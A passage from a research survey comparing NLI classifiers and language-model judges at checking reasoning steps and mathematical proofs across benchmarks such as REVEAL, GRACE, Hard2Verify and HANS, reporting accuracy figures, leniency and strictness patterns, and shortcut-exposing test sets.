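Some disagreements between annotators reflect different standards. If a passage describes an animal's prey, some annotators accept that the animal is a predator, while others want the passage to state it. "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan" is hard to label because Westworld is both a film and a television series, and the evidence credits Nolan only with directing the series' pilot. But low agreement on logical steps doesn't mean that validity is a matter of opinion, because the most common problem with those steps was arithmetic, where a calculator would settle most disputes.

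Only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct in every step. About 77% contained a step that the evidence did not fully support, and 18.5% contained a logical error. The 77% figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because 21 of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues inspected were true. In most of those cases the passage was relevant, but a reader needed extra knowledge to connect it with the step, for example that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery.

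### Opposite leanings on support and logic

Jacovi and colleagues compared four prompted judges with an NLI classifier based on T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They also tested FacTool, a fact-checking system built on GPT-3, but only on the support task. Each prompted judge saw up to eight worked examples. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Does the passage support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier steps? |
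|---|---|---|
| T5 NLI classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| FacTool | 71.1 | – |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The NLI classifier ranked first on support, ahead of a model almost fifty times its size, but last on logic. Between 80% and 85% of the logical steps were correct, so a judge that accepted every step would have scored about 45, and the classifier scored barely more than that.

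It erred mostly by rejecting correct steps. Its F1 was 57.6 on correct steps and 37.1 on wrong ones, which implies that it accepted only about four in ten of the correct steps. The prompted judges made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong steps. All four had an F1 above 85 on correct steps, but their F1 on wrong steps ranged from 32.2 (GPT-3) to 64.9 (PaLM-2-L). GPT-3's scores imply that it caught only about three in ten of the wrong steps.

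The classifier's training explains much of this. Its training pairs came from collections such as SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking set FEVER, where the conclusion is usually a simple claim and the premise is a short text that does or does not contain it, which is nearly the same as the support task. But a logical step may combine two earlier claims, do a calculation or rely on an unstated rule, and its conclusion may not resemble any single premise. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to these structures.

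They did not establish why the prompted judges were lenient. The worked examples are an unlikely cause because they contained equal numbers of each class. One possible explanation is that language models respond to whether a statement is plausible or familiar, and most steps in a fluent answer are both.

The support task also became harder when judges had to distinguish steps the passage contradicts from steps it neither supports nor contradicts. PaLM-2-L scored highest, though its score fell to 70.7. The T5 classifier, which returns only an entailment score, fell to 55.0.

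### One verdict or many

Jacovi and colleagues also used two methods to judge whether a whole answer was correct. In the first, a prompted judge read the question, the answer and the evidence, and gave one verdict. In the second, the same judge checked each step separately, and a program marked the answer incorrect if any step failed.

| Judge | One overall verdict | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 |
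| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 |

Every judge scored higher when it checked each step than when it gave a single verdict on the whole answer, and GPT-3's score doubled. Checking each step probably helps by counteracting leniency, since a judge that tends to accept has several chances to catch an error instead of one. It also draws on what the judges did well, because most faulty answers in REVEAL contain an unsupported fact and the judges were good at checking support.

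Judging step by step also made GPT-3 reject more correct answers. Its F1 scores and the share of correct answers imply that its single verdict passed about 79% of the faulty answers and rejected about 5% of the correct ones. Using the same calculation, its step-by-step judgments passed about 16% of the faulty answers and rejected about 35% of the correct ones. Step-by-step judging still did better overall in REVEAL because four in five answers were faulty. In a collection where most answers are correct, the extra false rejections would matter more, and a single verdict might do better.

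### People and models on longer premises

REVEAL uses human labels as the standard and does not show how well one person would score. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on the same items. The items came from ten existing datasets in which the premise is often several sentences long, with the labels reduced to whether or not the premise supports the conclusion. Three datasets came from NLI, five from questions about a passage and two from written explanations. A program turned each multiple-choice question into test items by combining the question with each option to form a statement. The statement with the right option counted as supported and the others as unsupported.

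On 100 items from each dataset, GPT-4 had an average macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for people. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on NLI data scored 0.63. The RoBERTa classifier beat GPT-4 on two of the three NLI datasets but scored well below it on most of the others, which is consistent with the T5 classifier's failure on REVEAL's logical steps.

The near-tie between people and GPT-4 hides large differences. People led by 0.13 on questions about social situations (SIQA) and by 0.11 on science explanations (Entailer). GPT-4 led by 0.12 on ANLI, an NLI set with longer premises, and by 0.13 on CosmosQA, which asks about everyday stories. Sanyal and colleagues sorted 400 items from these four datasets by the reasoning they require:

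- In about a quarter, the conclusion takes one simple step, such as a substitution or a negation. People did slightly better.
- About a fifth require several steps or pieces of information. One premise lists a film's makers and mentions that it adapts a 1991 novel, and the conclusion is that it was a book before it was a film. GPT-4 did much better.
- In the rest, the premise lacks a fact that the conclusion needs. People and GPT-4 did about equally well, and both sometimes filled in details about the people or events described that nothing in the text supported.

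Sanyal and colleagues suggest that people struggle with the second group because they can hold only about four items in short-term memory. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The labels are also a weak standard for some of the datasets. On CosmosQA, two people agreed only 51% of the time, which is close to chance if they were choosing between two labels. A wrong multiple-choice option is sometimes just less likely than the right one, so a reader can reasonably call it supported. GPT-4 may lead on CosmosQA partly because it is better at guessing which option the question-writer preferred.

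Training the judge to compare conclusions helped with this problem. Sanyal and colleagues trained one version of the open model Flan-T5 to classify each conclusion as supported or not, and another to give the better-supported of two conclusions a higher score. On CosmosQA, the classifier reached 0.66 and the ranking model reached 0.83. Over the full benchmark, the ranking model averaged 0.78 and GPT-4 averaged 0.79.

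They then used this model as a filter. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a language model write many chains for one question and take a vote on the answer. Sanyal and colleagues treated each chain as a premise and its answer as the conclusion, then took the vote only among the five chains with the highest entailment scores. Averaged over three multiple-choice datasets, accuracy rose by 6%. The gain was largest for weak models and only about 1.7% for ChatGPT, whose chains failed to support their answers less often. The filter does not check for errors within a chain, so a chain of false statements will pass if they lead to its answer.

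### Multi-hop questions and logic exams in 2026

The judges in REVEAL date from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far stronger. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a newer benchmark with comparable labels. It defines a step as faithful if the given text supports every claim in it, either directly or through a valid deduction. A faithful step is close to a sound step, except that one label covers both validity and groundedness. Ten language models wrote the chains. Half of the source datasets contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages, and the other half logic questions from law-school, business-school and civil-service exams.

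The test set has 437 chains and 2,044 steps. Four annotators worked in pairs, with two people labelling each step, and a fifth settled disagreements. Agreement was much higher than in REVEAL, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One reason may be that the annotators chose between two labels and could first reject unsuitable chains. Pham and colleagues had also removed more than half of the exam questions because the passage alone did not answer them, which avoids many disputes about background knowledge.

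| Judge | Multi-hop questions | Logic exams | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

The gap that REVEAL reported between checking support and checking logic no longer appears in every judge. GPT-5.4 still scored lower on the logic exams than on the multi-hop questions, where the main task is to compare claims with passages, but Gemini-3.1-Pro scored higher on the exams. The gap remains wide in the smaller Qwen3-8B, even after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model matched Gemma-4-31B on the multi-hop questions but stayed 12 points behind it on the exams.

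These scores understate how well the judges would do on ordinary steps. Pham and colleagues chose the test chains because three language-model judges had disagreed about them, whereas all three had agreed on 79% of steps in the full pool. This selection lowers scores most for models similar to those three, which came from the Gemma and Qwen families. The scores also can't be compared directly with REVEAL's, because both the steps and the measure differ.

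The instructions mattered as much as the choice between leading models. When Pham and colleagues removed a list of common error types from the prompt, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Asking about each step separately, rather than requesting all the labels at once, had no reliable benefit. It lowered Gemma's score by ten points and raised Qwen's by one. This does not contradict the advantage of step-by-step checking in REVEAL, which was over a single verdict on the whole answer.

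In GRACE, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Many faulty chains in ProcessBench also did.

### Legal reasoning

Legal steps are harder to label because they often depend on how a rule applies to particular facts. *LegalReasoner* (2025) reports accuracy on 160 hand-labelled steps about court cases from Hong Kong. DeBERTa, a small classifier network, was right on 71.2%, GPT-4 on 83.5% and a model fine-tuned for the task on 85.7%. The last two differ by only three or four steps, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned model also checks whether a step makes progress and has potential, so its task is broader than entailment.

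*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models but measures something further from entailment. GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each step covered what the court had considered. The model judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

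Raina and colleagues conclude that such judges are consistent with one another but are not a valid substitute for people. The human ratings are too noisy to support such a strong claim. Agreement among the students who gave the ratings was low (alpha = 0.09), largely because nearly all their ratings were near the top of the scale. If 0.09 is treated as the reliability of a single rater, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three students' ratings. On the simpler question of whether a required step was present, the judges matched the students in 96% to 98% of cases.

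*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing validity. It compares a checker built from several GPT-4o calls with human labels on 120 reasoning chains about American civil procedure. The checker uses some calls to detect misread rules and irrelevant premises, and others to catch invented facts by writing questions about a premise and answering them from the legal text. Depending on which model had written the chain, the checker caught 84% to 91% of faulty premises and passed 86% to 94% of good ones, for a balanced accuracy between 85% and 92%.

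That is a good result for a 2024 model, but the test was lenient. The researchers had developed their list of error types on the same chains, and the annotators saw the checker's explanations when deciding whether it agreed with them. The figures also cover only the premises. Mishra and colleagues found that their checker struggled to determine whether correct premises were sufficient for the conclusion, which is an entailment judge's task.

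## Judges compared with expert labels on mathematical proofs

Trained mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof has a gap, so their labels are closer to strict entailment than labels on general-knowledge or legal steps. These labels are expensive, so researchers began with problems that are quicker to mark.

### From short answers to proofs

PRM800K and ProcessBench are the best-known early sets of human labels on mathematical steps. Lightman and colleagues made PRM800K mainly to train judges, though other researchers have since inserted errors into its solutions to make a test. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, and Pandit and colleagues classify only 10.3% of its problems as open-ended. The rest have a short final answer that a program can check against a stored answer.

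A judge's task is easier when a problem has a short final answer. If the judge can solve the problem, or memorized the answer in training, it can flag a solution with a different answer as containing an error without checking the steps. A proof has no such answer to compare, so the judge must rely on the steps alone.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test judges on proofs by strong models. They took 80 problems published in 2024 or 2025 from ten sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. After the researchers removed badly formatted solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total, and 78.5% of the remaining solutions answered open-ended questions.

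Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could use software, the internet and language models. Each solution went through one round of grading and three of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, or about 510 hours for the whole set.

A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, used a theorem without meeting its conditions, left out a case or depended on an earlier wrong step. A phrase such as "by a similar argument" passed only if the annotator had confirmed that the argument carried over. The judges' instructions included the same rule about steps that depend on earlier wrong ones. Under these strict rules, 780 steps were wrong, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

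| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% |

The judges differ much more in how many wrong steps they catch than in how many correct steps they accept. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an equality between polynomials in general but proved it at only one point. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out.

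GPT-5 did better on whole solutions than on steps. It accepted 36 of the 42 correct solutions and rejected 148 of the 158 faulty ones. The average faulty solution has about five wrong steps, partly because of the rule on inherited errors, and a judge needs to catch only one of them to reject the solution. Even so, 10 of the 46 solutions that GPT-5 accepted were faulty.

The process reward model in the last row of the table shows that a result on short solutions can be a poor guide to performance on proofs. Its harmonic mean for finding the first error was 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The second figure is rough because it seems to come from only 100 solutions. The published rates fit 10 of 18 correct solutions and 23 of 82 faulty ones, which suggests that the researchers used the other half of the set to choose the threshold. The drop is still too large to be due to chance,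 but its cause is less clear because Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger solution writers and stricter labels.

Longer reasoning helped the judges. gpt-oss-120b's harmonic mean on steps rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. But when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the score barely changed. If a judge tends to overlook the same error each time, voting can't catch it.

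Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models that wrote solutions judge its own. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This result is easy to achieve, though, because a judge that accepts every step would match the writer's share, and one that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones would exceed it.

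### Recovering two rates from two averages

When a paper publishes only the balanced accuracy *B* and the harmonic mean *H*, a short calculation recovers the two rates behind them. With *a* and *r* as before (the shares of correct steps accepted and wrong steps caught), the definitions give:

a + r = 2B and 2ar / (a + r) = H, so ar = BH

Two numbers with a known sum and product are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

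a, r = B ± √(B(B − H))

For GPT-4.1, *B* is 0.5617 and *H* is 0.2466. The square root of 0.5617 × 0.3151 is 0.4207, so the rates are 0.982 and 0.141. Telling which rate is which requires the full results in the table above. GPT-4.1 caught only 110 of the 780 wrong steps, so 0.141 is its rate on wrong steps.

The method needs averages with decimals. Rounded to whole numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two averages are both 83%, which would imply that both rates are 83%. The actual rates are 88% and 79%.

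The same calculation shows how often GPT-5 rejected a solution at the right place. When Pandit and colleagues identified the first error from GPT-5's step labels, its balanced accuracy was 76.72% and its harmonic mean was 75.66%, which implies an accuracy of 85.7% on correct solutions and 67.7% on faulty ones. GPT-5 therefore located the first error in about 107 of the 148 faulty solutions it rejected. In the other 41 (28%), it either objected to a correct step or missed the first error and caught a later one.

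### Newer models on the same solutions

*LeanPRM* includes results for four commercial models from 2026 and a four-billion-parameter judge trained on PRM800K. The ProcessBench column gives the harmonic mean, and the other two columns give balanced accuracy on whole solutions. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. Here a proof counts as correct only if it scored 7.

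| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

On ProcessBench, the small judge scores about as well as the four commercial models and beats one of them. On proofs, it trails all four by at least 17 points. It accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although only 30% were correct. The judge probably scores well on ProcessBench because the solutions there resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench is therefore no longer very useful for distinguishing strong judges from weak ones.

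None of the newer models beats the 89.7% that GPT-5 scored on whole solutions in Hard2Verify a year earlier. The comparison gives no sign of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that judges have become worse. The two groups of researchers used different instructions, and with only 42 correct solutions, changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by 1.2 points.

### Accuracy and repeatability

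Strong models are expensive to run on every proof, so several groups have asked whether smaller ones are good enough. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones, two sizes each of gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. The models checked proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench without seeing a reference solution or marking scheme.

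Averaged over the datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. That is a narrow range for models of such different sizes, but the models differed more in how often they accepted flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues call this error a "false negative", while this report calls it a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher for the small models than for the commercial ones, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so it shows only about half of the difference in false acceptances, which matter most to someone who relies on accepted proofs.

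The researchers also measured each judge's self-consistency, which is how often it gave the same verdict all three times it was asked the same question. The small models scored up to 25 points lower than the commercial ones. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts for 76.8% of proofs. A judge would get about the same figure if its verdict never changed on 69% of proofs and was random, with even odds, on the other 31%, since three random verdicts agree a quarter of the time. Such a judge may pass a borderline proof on one run and fail it on another.

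Self-consistency alone does not show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that accepts everything is perfectly consistent. Low self-consistency does indicate that a single verdict may not be repeatable.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt gave few instructions, one set out a grading scheme, and one required a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. It made judges reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap. A judge's published accuracy therefore may not hold for the same model with another prompt.

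### Two ways to pass a flawed proof

Naik and colleagues read judges' explanations for accepting flawed proofs and found two recurring failures. Both appear in verdicts by gpt-oss-120b.

In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument. One proof combined several inequalities in a way that algebra does not allow. The judge restated this step in its explanation and approved it without deriving the result independently.

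In the second, the judge supplies the missing argument itself. Another proof left out part of a case analysis, and the judge filled in its own justification and accepted the proof as if the writer had given it. This confuses whether the conclusion can be proved with whether this text proves it. A strong mathematician may be especially prone to the mistake, since the gap is easy for them to fill. People and GPT-4 similarly filled in details that the text did not support on Sanyal and colleagues' test items.

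One prompt uses the second failure, the judge's tendency to fill gaps, to detect those gaps. Under this prompt, the judge must repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair required any real change. If the judge fills a gap, the repair is evidence that the gap was there.

### Combining twelve prompts

The researchers next had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120b detect more errors, using 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini had described the error in each proof with access to the reference solution, and the researchers inspected 15 of these descriptions. The search produced 12 prompts. The judge found the described error in 137 of the 140 proofs when the results of all 12 prompts were combined, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

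Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have much of the mathematical ability they need, but that ordinary prompts fail to draw it out. The result only partly supports this, because 12 attempts will find more errors than one but will also raise more false alarms. With some of these prompts, the models rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs, so a judge that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced a rejection would be useless.

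A second search therefore looked for a combination that also accepted correct proofs. The resulting judge makes 12 calls per proof and accepts the proof if at least 8 of them accept it. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven check for particular problems, such as a theorem used without its conditions or a proof of something other than what the question asks.

On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The paper's abstract gives 9.1 points as the largest gain in accuracy, but this gain is 9.7 points. Twelve calls with the same prompt did less well, as did a single call with all the instructions merged. Different prompts probably help because their mistakes are less alike, so a vote can cancel more of them.

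With the combined prompts, gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench and rejected 14% of the correct ones. These figures may overstate its accuracy, since the prompt search used 200 proofs from that collection. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more of the correct ones. The two judges had similar average accuracy, but the smaller gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly three times as many flawed proofs.

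### University proofs and stated reasons

In all these tests, a judge gets full credit for rejecting a flawed proof, even if its reason is bad. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often this happens. They had experts with doctoral-level training examine 888 proofs that language models wrote for problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks, a student contest and doctoral qualifying exams.

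The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. Only a fatal error makes a proof invalid, so a proof with a small slip may still be valid here, even though the same slip would fail a solution in Hard2Verify.

Each judge had to give a verdict and explain it. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. The table shows that gpt-oss-120b is a poor judge of the proofs themselves, but comparing two explanations is much easier. Its scores for the explanations agreed with experts' scores in 96.7% of cases.

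| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, gave an inadequate reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. The figure is similar to one from Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 placed the first error at the wrong step in 28% of its correct rejections, although the two measures differ. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but gave the right reason for 92% of those it rejected.

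GPT-5.5's mistakes on valid proofs suggest why it sometimes rejects flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that it had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. It treated ordinary omissions, equivalent wordings and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. It may reject some flawed proofs for the same reasons, without finding the real flaw. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5 missed the real flaw in 45% of flawed proofs but still rejected two-fifths of the proofs whose flaw it missed. It rejected only one-fifth of valid proofs, so the flawed ones may also have had more small faults for it to object to.

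These rates are probably worse than a judge would achieve on a random sample of proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had given conflicting verdicts and discarded those that were easy for that model.

On 31 proof problems at the qualifying-exam level, the models that solved more problems also rejected more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), and the correlation between problem-solving and the harmonic mean of the rejection and acceptance rates was only 0.21. Choosing the best problem-solver as the judge will therefore reduce false acceptances more reliably than it improves overall accuracy.

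### Whether a small judge is enough

The best evidence for small judges comes from tests that showed them a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) had five models grade a sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with a reference proof for each. A grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human decision on 87.5% of proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. The differences between the three models are within the margin of error, but gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much as Opus.

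Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs. The published precision and recall imply that a majority vote accepted 16% of the proofs that human graders had failed and rejected 9% of those they had passed. When all three judges had to agree to pass a proof, false acceptances fell to 7% and false rejections rose to 22%. Overall agreement with the human graders was similar under both rules (86.3% for the majority vote and 87.9% for the unanimous one), so a user can choose which error to reduce with little effect on overall accuracy. Even under the unanimous rule, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

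Assigning an exact grade to a proof is harder than deciding whether it passes. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions from the 2025 USA olympiad to make 48 proofs with a range of grades. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70 under standard prompting, and without them the best reached 0.53. However, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without a reference solution, and the researchers found that such models often failed to follow it.

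The case for small judges is therefore sound for pass-or-fail marking of olympiad proofs with a reference solution, but much weaker elsewhere. In Grayzel's test, gpt-oss-120b by itself accepted about 18% of the proofs that people had failed. In Kong and colleagues' test, where it had no reference solution and the proofs were harder to judge, it accepted 61% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of them. The second test is the better guide to how a judge would perform on new mathematics, which has no reference solution.

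But a large model is not necessarily strict, since Claude Opus 4.8 was as lenient as gpt-oss-120b. Training on expert labels may matter more than size. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts'. The final system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. On 94 proofs held out from training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

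There is also some evidence from the trained judge that checking reasons is worthwhile even if the user only needs a verdict. A version rewarded only for verdicts rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs, and one also rewarded for explanations rejected 72.1%, with almost no change on valid proofs. That difference is only a few proofs in a set of 94. The stronger argument for checking reasons is that someone trying to repair a flawed proof will work on the wrong step if the judge's objection is wrong, although the error doesn't matter to someone who simply discards the proof.

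### Proofs at research level

Research papers are longer than competition solutions and leave more unsaid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small test on 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. The ordinary judges missed the false statements in the flawed proofs and rejected valid proofs over standard conventions that the text did not spell out. The study's own, more careful judge also had trouble with conventions. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described as positive semi-definite. The judge objected because the definition allows zeros on the diagonal, which was correct by strict entailment, but the human expert had assumed that such matrices have none.

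One remedy is to separate finding an error from confirming it. Nie, Ye and colleagues did this with a system called OSVerify, described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One component divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each, with access to the full proof. A second component examines each possible error several times, each time classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious. The system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error exceeds a threshold.

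The researchers tested the method with gpt-oss-120b and allowed it to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On Hard2Verify, it rejected 84.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 69.2% for a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts. On a set of research-level problems, it rejected 58.0%, compared with 35.9% for the vote. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

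Nie, Ye and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on real papers. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints in one group, and experts confirmed them, although the main results survived correction. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had missed this error in 12 rounds of checks. In another case, OpenAI's tools passed a repaired proof in three reviews, although it still contained a fatal error.

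These cases show that several clean reviews by the strongest models do not establish that a proof is correct. Because they are successes chosen to illustrate a new tool, with no count of its missed errors or false alarms, they can't be used to estimate how often such reviews fail. To measure this, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, a benchmark of how well models find problems in research papers.

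## Test sets built to expose shortcuts in entailment models

Many judges accept most of the flawed proofs they are given. One possible cause is a shortcut, a rule that usually produces the right label without checking whether the premises support the conclusion. An ordinary NLI test can't reveal a shortcut, because its items come from the same source as the training items, so a rule that works on one set works on the other. Researchers have therefore built test sets on which particular shortcuts give the wrong answer.

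### Guessing from the conclusion alone

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to hide the premise. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the premise, so a classifier given only the conclusion should do no better than one that always outputs the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the conclusions in SNLI and MNLI.

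| Test set | Most common label | Conclusion only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from how paid workers wrote the conclusions. They read a premise and wrote one conclusion for each label, and many used the same quick methods. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they added a purpose, such as saying that a woman was selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, they added a "not" or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample conclusions included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

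An NLI classifier that sees both texts can learn the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if the conclusion-only classifier labelled it correctly and hard if it did not. The best of three NLI classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of this drop is probably due to pairs with wrong or debatable labels, which are more likely to end up in the hard group. The classifier must also have used the premise to some extent to score 72.7% on pairs that the conclusion-only classifier got wrong.

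Other NLI datasets have the same problem as SNLI and MNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which conclusion-only classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Having language models write the conclusions does not solve the problem. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers used three language models to recreate part of SNLI, and conclusion-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the new versions. These classifiers were stronger than the one from 2018, which explains some of the increase. Still, training a judge on pairs written by a language model is at least as risky as training it on pairs written by people.

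### Word overlap

For *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the researchers built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers accept a conclusion because its words appear in the premise. It covers three forms of this shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: accept any conclusion made up of words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
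- Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI does little to steer a classifier away from these rules. Among the training pairs where every word of the conclusion appears in the premise, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time.

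HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The conclusion follows in half of them. In the rest it does not, and a model that relies on the shortcut wrongly accepts it. McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on MNLI. The last two columns list figures for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, in that order.

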